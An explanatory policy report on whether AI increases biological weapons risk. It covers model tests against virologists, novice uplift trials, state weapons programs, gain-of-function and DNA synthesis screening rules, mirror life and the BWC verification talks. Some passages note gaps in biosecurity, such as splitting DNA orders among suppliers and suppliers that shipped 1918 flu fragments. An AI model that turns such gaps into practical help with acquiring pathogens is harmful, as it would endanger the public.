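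For the rivalry, faster experiments matter more than cheaper protein, which has no obvious military use. An automated laboratory could speed up the design-build-test-learn cycle, which would favor countries that have laboratories as well as good AI. China is well placed for that. Teran describes a science hub in Shanghai that combines AI drug design, chemical synthesis, and cell and animal studies in one place. She expects that within two to five years there will be laboratories in which models continuously design molecules, test them and retrain on the results. A lead in biotechnology might then grow by itself, as some people expect a lead in AI to do.

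### Tests on expert biology problems

AI companies and outside evaluators also give models written problems and compare their answers with those of scientists. The best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering in their own specialties. That model, OpenAI's o3 from early 2025, outscored 94 percent of the virologists, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026).

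Newer models have done better. Teran reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, solved 30 percent of a set of data-analysis problems that a panel of experts could not solve. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Both companies judged that their models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but neither thought its model could replace an expert in developing a new weapon capable of causing a catastrophe.

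The latest results are less dramatic. The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls the model highly capable but finds a mixture of gains and losses compared with earlier models, with no distinct jump. AI can advance for seven months without a matching improvement in biology. The older tests may also be too easy to distinguish two very good models.

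A more basic problem with written tests is that real experiments are messier than exam questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests built from published charts can leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test, which asked models to predict the results of unpublished experiments. This is much closer to the help a trained scientist would want, but the test used only 21 results from seven academics, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

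### What novices can do with AI

Uplift trials test what people can do with AI, which is harder to measure than what AI can do alone. The size of the uplift depends heavily on whether the task involves hands-on lab work.

AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with little knowledge of biology on eight sets of problems. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models often did better by themselves than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

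In a laboratory trial, novices with AI did only slightly better than those without it, and the difference may have been due to chance. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest trial of its kind. Half the novices had only the internet. The others also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on harmless tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus.

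Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference too small to show an effect. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

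Participants with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks went by, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource.

A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens a common interpretation of the trial. Many readers had taken the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and can't easily write down. The study looked at a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing correctly, but only 29 went into the laboratory with the right materials and a method that could work. The others often fell short because the AI had given them bad advice.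 Of the 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

If the 31 who went wrong had received good advice and then succeeded as often as those who chose the right materials, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose the right materials may also be better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could easily find a larger effect.

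Smaller studies don't settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024, RAND compared 15 teams playing attackers and found no significant uplift from AI. Anthropic's laboratory trial of eight people found none either. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) discusses a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose results leaned in favor of AI, but the pilot had only ten participants.

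One study, the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), did use newer models. Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for a hazardous project, ten using its own model, Beam, and ten using the Chinese model Kimi. Most scored zero with either model, and Reflection concluded that neither offers material uplift to novices. However, the sample was very small and there was no comparison group without AI. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

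| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | AI or internet only, on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Mid-2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | AI and internet or internet only, in a laboratory | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 percent without | Mid-2025 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 people | With or without AI, in a laboratory | Leaned toward AI, but too small to tell | 2025 or earlier |
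| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Beam or Kimi, written plans only | Median score of zero for both | 2026 |

### Why a government is different

A government with a weapons program can hire trained biologists, so it would have little use for the help with basic technique that a novice needs. But it might gain a lot from better designs, because each failed experiment delays its work.

A hypothetical program needs ten rounds of experiments, each taking eight weeks, including one week for design, for a total of 80 weeks. If AI made design instantaneous, the program would still take 70 weeks. If AI's designs were good enough to halve the number of rounds, it would take 40 weeks or less. The value of AI to a state therefore depends mostly on how many failed rounds it prevents, which the novice trials weren't designed to measure.

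Physical testing stays slow because living things grow at their own pace and respond in ways that models don't predict. In January 2020, Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December. Most of that time went into testing it and learning to make it in bulk, which better design software would have shortened only a little. A weapons program could skip the safety trials, but it would still have to test whether its product worked.

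Some evidence indicates that AI helps trained people more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, 50 experts gained 0.88 points on a 10-point accuracy scale and 50 students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found a clearer effect when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

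All of these experts wrote plans instead of doing experiments. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that researchers have been testing the wrong people, since experts will benefit first and matter more. That argument is right if the concern is states. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed were also trained, and they wanted help with research.

AI could also help a state keep a biological weapons program secret. One defector was enough to expose the huge Soviet program. If AI and robots let a much smaller team do the same work, fewer people could reveal it to rivals. This may matter more than any improvement in the weapons, but no experiment has tested it.

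Most safeguards now under discussion would do little about such a program. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) summarizes a policy analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state mostly has to be deterred.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

People who think AI favors attackers point out that it keeps removing obstacles that used to protect everyone. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology require only basic laboratory skills, which a determined person can learn. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. An attacker also needs only one pathogen to work, and doesn't have to prove to a regulator that it is safe.

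A counterargument is that knowledge and skill have never been the only obstacles to biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Very few people who could attempt one want to. Axios's *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) says that even AI-designed biology takes a huge amount of manual work.

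Organization also matters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but it failed repeatedly to harm people with germs. The Soviet Union had far more of both and never finished a biological warhead for its long-range missiles. AI might have solved some of their technical problems, but it would have helped less with a commander who wouldn't listen to bad news or with deciding what the weapons were for.

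These arguments are partly about different attackers. Jia and colleagues are mainly concerned with individuals, for whom basic skill may be the last obstacle. Biologists have rarely carried out attacks, but that is weak evidence about governments, which can order people to do work they would never choose. For states, the strongest reason for doubt is still that the weapons have so little military use, and none of the AI experiments bears on that directly.

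Defenders can use the same tools. According to Teran, scientists have used AI to design proteins that stick to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do, which could speed up the search for treatments.

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for the United States to invest in AI for spotting outbreaks, diagnosing disease, developing vaccines and drugs, and tracing where a germ came from. These ideas are good but unproven. Most of the evidence on AI for defense, as for attack, is about design. After designing a vaccine, a defender still has the harder job of making it for millions of people and persuading them to take it.

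Tracing a germ to its source, known as attribution, may matter most between states. Guerra argues that terrorists are less likely to attack if they expect others to detect the outbreak, trace it to its origin and contain it quickly. The same prospect might deter a government, because secrecy is one of the few advantages biological weapons have over bombs. But the evidence would have to identify the attacker beyond reasonable doubt, and a rival could dismiss an AI's finding as propaganda. Russia and China already accuse the United States of secret weapons work on much weaker evidence.

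Better defenses can also look threatening to rivals. A country that could make a vaccine in weeks would have less reason to fear that a contagious weapon would infect its own people. Sharing vaccines and early-warning data with other governments would help, since a rival that is also protected has less to fear.

The experiments suggest that AI makes attack somewhat easier for people who have some training but few resources. They don't show that AI gives one great power an offensive advantage over another. Both powers would have capable models, and the slow physical work would limit both. The case for a large military advantage depends on automated laboratories becoming much more flexible.

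### What evidence would change minds

Better trials could narrow the disagreement. Those who think AI favors attackers ought to be less worried if people with a year or two of laboratory training used the best 2026 models and still finished no more work than a group with only the internet. The trial would need several hundred participants, because so few people finished in Hong and colleagues' trial that its sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

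Skeptics ought to change their minds if experienced teams with AI completed difficult but harmless projects in far less time, or with far fewer people, than equally good teams without it. A high success rate for AI-designed phages outside the well-studied families would also count, because it would mean that design depends less on trial and error. More high scores on written tests shouldn't persuade them, because models were already outscoring virologists on such tests in early 2025, yet novices who used models in the laboratory got little help from them.

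Some uncertainty would remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that experts find uplift hard to measure, partly because biological data are uncertain and conditions vary from place to place. Models also improve faster than researchers can run trials. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models.

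Governments may act before they have good evidence. Berke thinks American lawmakers want to see a "shocking demonstration" before they act, and a dramatic result with a harmless virus could frighten a rival government even if it had no military value. The most informative trial, in which an army's scientists tested how much faster AI made them at building viruses, could also frighten a rival, even if the viruses were harmless. The scientists would have a good defensive reason to run it, but a foreign intelligence agency would have trouble telling it from the first stage of a weapons program.

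## Rules for risky research: does competition weaken oversight?

The fourth prediction was that governments would loosen safety rules for fear of falling behind a rival. Since 2025, the United States has done roughly the opposite for the most dangerous biological research. It has barred federal funding for experiments that make germs more dangerous, including work to create mirror-image organisms, and tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA. When officials mentioned China, they usually described it as a country with unsafe laboratories, which is a reason for stricter rules. The prediction is more accurate for drug approval and AI, where companies have a lot of money at stake.

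### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, but some could make a germ more dangerous to people. In 2011, two teams revealed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Supporters said such work would help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature, but critics said an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

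American policy has gone back and forth since then. The Obama administration paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. The first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and added a layer of review. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it.

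In the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump called for suspending dangerous federally funded research and gave his science office 120 days to write new rules. The office missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

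On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) finally issued its policy, which lists seven outcomes that federal money may no longer support. They include making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban covers any project that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. If scientists think the ban might cover their work, a new independent board has to conclude that it doesn't before an agency can fund the work. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be ineligible for new money for up to five years.

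The ban is not absolute, because under a footnote reviewers must weigh a project's value for new vaccines and drugs against the possible harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to a Chinese magazine article republished by Huxiu (2026). Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

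Microbiologists were more hostile. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its objection was about preparedness, whereas an AI company objecting to a new rule would probably have brought up China.

The policy is still taking effect. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the independent board are in place. Laboratories that take no federal money face no ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no single law on biosafety, and that only the program for listed germs and toxins has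 enforceable legal penalties.

### China as a reason for caution

Trump's order does invoke a rival, China. It accuses the Biden administration of approving research funding there, where the United States has little oversight, and says COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) connects the order to the administration's theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also names Iran. The July policy goes further and forbids federal funding for any life science research in a "country of concern", even if the research is harmless.

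So rivalry helped tighten the American rules, contrary to the prediction. It may still have weakened oversight of research in China, since a funder can attach safety conditions to a grant. But that influence was never strong. American health officials barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding in 2023, after it failed to hand over laboratory records they had requested.

China's rules also followed accidents. In 2004, researchers at a national virology laboratory in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak they started infected nine people and killed one. Later that year, China issued regulations that sort germs into four classes and require official approval for experiments on the most dangerous. The biosecurity law of 2021 added rules for biotechnology in general. Only organizations established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must register it or get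 permission. On paper, the Chinese system is broader than the American one because it applies no matter who pays for the research. Outsiders have little way of knowing how well officials enforce it.

Competition could still weaken the American policy. Agencies can ask the board for a fast review, within 30 days, of research they consider critical to national security. A government would be most tempted to request one if it feared a rival's weapons program, and the public might never learn what the board had approved.

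The other exception is for AI. Scientists may use federal money to design a new germ on a computer, so long as no "entity of concern" takes part, and the ban applies only once they plan to make the germ. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in hazardous biology without banning it. The Trump administration has taken the lighter approach in the part of biology closest to the AI race, although the policy doesn't give competition as the reason and a design on a computer can't infect anyone.

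### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks what is being ordered and who is ordering it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. DNA companies began screening voluntarily in the following years. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen.

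In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the 2024 DNA screening rule within 90 days. They finished 15 months late, but the new policy, dated November 5, 2026, is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to federally funded scientists must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

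The old voluntary system needed strengthening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posed as an organization with no laboratory and ordered pieces of the 1918 flu virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped pieces that would have been enough to reconstruct it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that the new policy will make misuse harder but that someone could still split an order among several companies (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover.

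The biggest gap is private customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists drug companies among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, and most of their orders don't involve federal grants. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require screening for all customers. The House also has a bipartisan bill, but Congress has passed neither.

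On June 3, a group of 69 AI and national security leaders published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. They included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the NSCEB (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that executives of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but companies that screen carefully have a commercial reason to want it. Screening raises their costs and slows their deliveries, and a law would remove the advantage this gives to less careful competitors.

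The AI executives had less to lose, because the bill regulates other companies' products. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers. The executives could still be right, because a DNA order is one of the last points at which someone can stop a dangerous design before anyone makes it, whichever model helped produce the design.

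Other governments are at very different stages.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life science funding, through their suppliers |
| European Union | Proposed law of December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All sellers and makers, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
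| New Zealand | Bill, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Would bind private companies |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though large companies have promised to screen |

Those Chinese companies include BGI and Tsingke, which belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group whose members agree to screen. BGI therefore follows the same private code as the leading American suppliers, even though the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. They attribute this mostly to cost and the lack of any national policy, and found little active opposition to screening.

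Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could spread without a treaty. American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wanted their business would have to screen orders. This would work much better with a law covering all American buyers than with the present policy. The EU has a similar opportunity. It has put mandatory screening into a law meant largely to make European biotechnology more competitive, so European officials evidently don't think screening will make Europe lose the race.

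Rivalry has probably weakened oversight somewhat, though, even if no one has relaxed a rule. A buyer turned away by an American company can try a Chinese company, which would want to know about the refusal. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the two countries can stop them from sharing this kind of information.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror cell, which nobody can build yet, would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

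Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked laboratories not to make them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defenses. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect them either. The scientists thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

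One signatory, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. Scientists at Chinese institutions also signed, so the request did not come only from the West. A UNESCO bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal funding. According to Huxiu, no government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense this early.

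Mirror life is the clearest example of restraint in biology, but it is an easy case. It resembles the useless weapon in the earlier payoff table, because a country that raced ahead alone would endanger its own people and crops. Few people have had to give up anything valuable, either. Restraint will be harder if companies want mirror-image versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Such machinery could produce long-lasting drugs but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell.

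### The argument against regulating AI

The fear of falling behind China is a standard argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters reason that whoever reaches the most advanced AI first may gain a lasting advantage and that safety rules slow companies down, so the national security benefit of speed outweighs any risk the rules would reduce. OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters said that state rules would let China win the race, but the measure didn't become law.

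Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He has three replies:

- **The lead wouldn't last.** The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up safeguards permanently for an advantage that might disappear within a year.
- **Rules needn't slow companies much.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm, and Abiri cites research finding that environmental rules have generally had small effects on competitiveness.
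- **Deregulation makes a country less safe.** It leaves people more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to AI-assisted biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

The first reply is weaker than it looks because a small gap in test scores can mean a lead of several months, and small leads in AI may grow. Whether the second reply holds depends on the rule. A carmaker that meets an emissions standard can still sell its cars on time, but an AI company that must wait for a safety test can't release its model until the test is done. The third reply is the strongest because it holds even if rules are expensive and leads last. If an unsafe system can harm the country that builds it, that country gains little from building it first.

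Governments already accept something like the third reply for gain-of-function research, where being first would bring a country little money or power. The expected rewards in AI are enormous. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why the riskiest biology got stricter rules

COVID-19 probably mattered most. Scientists still argue about where the virus came from, but the possibility of a laboratory accident was enough to change the politics, and Trump's order cites the pandemic. AI has had no comparable event. The order also attacks the Biden administration, which suggests that domestic anger over the pandemic influenced it at least as much as fear of China did.

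Biologists also have a longer habit of reviewing each other's experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, and the NIH issued its first safety guidelines the next year. University committees have checked experiments against those guidelines ever since. This history helps explain why scientists warned against mirror life and why DNA companies screened orders before they were required to, but it doesn't explain the July policy, which many microbiologists opposed.

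Money better explains which research the government restricted. Dangerous gain-of-function work earns companies very little, and much of it depends on federal grants, so officials could stop it by withholding funding, without going through Congress or fighting a large industry. Restricting the most advanced AI models would require both, because they come from private companies with vast revenues. The same pattern appears within biology, where the new rules are strict for scientists with grants but mostly leave private laboratories alone. This is partly because the law lets a president attach conditions to federal money far more easily than regulate a business.

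### Where competition does loosen the rules

The prediction fits drug approval better, because officials and advisers do cite China when they ask for faster approval. The NSCEB's call for simpler regulation is one example, and in May 2026 its executive director joined a panel on how the FDA could respond to the rise of China's biotechnology industry. Faster approval weakens oversight when companies have to provide less evidence that a product is safe, but an agency can also shorten the wait without weakening oversight, by hiring more reviewers.

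Some changes both tighten and loosen oversight. In August 2026, the NIH proposed replacing its old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). This looks like ordinary good management, and the NIH's stated reasons concern the changing nature of science, not China.

Cuts to government staff may have weakened American oversight more than any rule change. Mehta and Hopkins report that reductions in staff and budgets have stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. These cuts were part of a drive to shrink the whole federal government, so competition explains them poorly. A government worried about Chinese biology would have had good reason to keep the staff.

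The 2026 policies rebuild some of this capacity, at least on paper, by creating the independent review board and giving NIST a large role in screening. But NIST's new duties depend on funding that it may not get. Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the screening policy real progress, told *Science* that the agency has a great deal to do in very little time. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging Trump to restore the White House's own biodefense capacity.

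## Treaties and talks: can rivals check each other's biology?

Rivals can check some of each other's biology, but nobody has proposed a method that would reliably find a small weapons program a government wanted to hide. The fifth prediction was that agreements would fail over verification, because negotiators couldn't settle how much inspectors may see. That fits the failures of the 1990s and 2001 fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the current talks in Geneva, where diplomats have argued mostly about export controls, money and who gets to decide, and haven't yet reached inspections.

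### What an inspector would look for

A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a missile treaty, because inspectors can count missile silos but a biological weapons program might occupy only a few rooms in an ordinary research building. There may be no stockpile to find, since a government can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow the rest when it wants them. The host also has legitimate reasons to limit what inspectors see, because a company's microbes and growing conditions may be its most valuable secrets.

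The technology policy analyst James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts at control even considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also produce biological weapons. He adds that checking from a distance can go badly wrong. In 1998, the United States bombed a drug factory in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show weapons work. (American officials actually suspected the factory of making an ingredient for nerve gas, not germs, but the difficulty is the same.)

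Iraq is the best test of what on-site inspectors can do. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors there had far more power than any treaty would give them, but they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons agents. Iraq had disguised its main factory, Al Hakam, as an animal feed plant, and inspectors had already been inside it. Trade records exposed the program by showing that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for bacteria. Iraq's hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that. Verification can therefore work in biology, but in Iraq it required the country's defeat, years of access and a purchase too large to explain.

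### The visits of the 1990s and the protocol of 2001

The clearest case of inspections breaking down over how much inspectors may see involved Russia, the United States and Britain. In September 1992, months after Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet program had existed, the three governments agreed to exchange visits. American and British teams went to civilian plants in Russia, and Russian teams went to plants in the United States and Britain, including one owned by the drug company Pfizer. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow, but the governments couldn't agree on the terms. The visits stopped, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

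Meanwhile, members of the BWC were negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. By spring 2001, after six years, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites, such as vaccine plants. A new international organization would have sent small teams on short visits to some of these sites, chosen at random, and the host would have had a large say in what they saw. A government that suspected another of breaking the treaty could have asked for an explanation and, if unsatisfied, requested an investigation.

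On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States couldn't support the draft, even with changes. His government thought that the visits would do little to catch a cheater but could expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls. The first two objections can both be true, as in the "dead zone" argument. A visitor to a declared vaccine plant could learn how the company makes its vaccine but nothing about a secret laboratory in another city.

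Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed the secret American biodefense projects, one of which had built a model germ bomb. Under the protocol, the United States would have had to decide whether to declare such work. This gave it a more specific reason to dislike inspections than the difficulty of checking biology.

Politics also partly explains the US refusal. The Bush administration rejected the Kyoto climate agreement the same year and announced its withdrawal from a missile defense treaty. European governments were ready to work from Tóth's draft even though their drug companies also had plenty of secrets, so commercial secrecy can't have been an absolute barrier. Other countries had objections too, and several wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls. Because the United States rejected the protocol first, we don't know whether China, Russia or Iran would have accepted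 it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the remaining treaty as essentially a "gentleman's agreement" and finds that verification talks have largely stagnated since.

### Four years of talks in Geneva

In 2022, BWC members agreed to set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. It has negotiated for 60 days over four years, and it works by consensus, so any member can block the result. Its chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), hoping members would adopt it that December. They didn't, and he has revised it many times since.

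The draft would create three bodies:

- **A science mechanism** would tell members about advances that affect the treaty. It would include a committee of up to 25 experts.
- **A cooperation mechanism** would help countries get equipment, training and assistance for peaceful biology.
- **A new working group on compliance and verification** would discuss how members might check on each other.

Even complete success would therefore produce only an agreement to start talking about verification after the treaty's next review conference, in 2027.

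Diplomats have already argued about what the new group may discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the United States wanted the group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful exchange. Including it would let members examine whether rich countries are unfairly refusing to sell them equipment. Members also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary.

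In August, diplomats reached a compromise on scope by using the treaty's own language. According to a United Nations transcript, the new group would discuss activities that Article I prohibits, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the session, members had agreed on almost all of this list, probably because it doesn't require any country to admit inspectors.

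CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the whole draft. But each agreed paragraph counts only if members accept the entire report, and the remaining text includes the oldest dispute, over export controls. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused license, while exporters want to keep the sole right to decide. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes transfer controls as deeply contested, but reports good progress on the science mechanism. The more governments restrict biotechnology sales for commercial advantage, the harder it is for them to present export controls as a safety measure.

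Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC. Russia also blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025. The United States has raised objections too. It opposed accepting money from donors that aren't BWC members, such as the European Union, and in August it proposed deleting a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines.

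The Tianjin guidelines, published in 2021, are principles for scientists' codes of conduct. China promotes them, but Tianjin University wrote them with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of science academies. Earlier drafts of the Working Group's report would have "endorsed" them. China had accepted the weaker "acknowledge" and said it would go no further. The American proposal would have removed from the text one of the few joint American and Chinese contributions to biosecurity. This is a small example of rivalry getting in the way of a safety measure that neither country has any evident reason to fear.

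The final session opened on December 7, 2026, and was due to last five days. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also pointed out that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). When the session opened, members still hadn't agreed on the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of their annual meeting or the remaining language on export controls.

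A failure would set the talks back years, because the review conference after 2027 isn't until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered about turning to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. Because it covers only the use of weapons, it could support investigations of alleged attacks but not inspections of laboratories.

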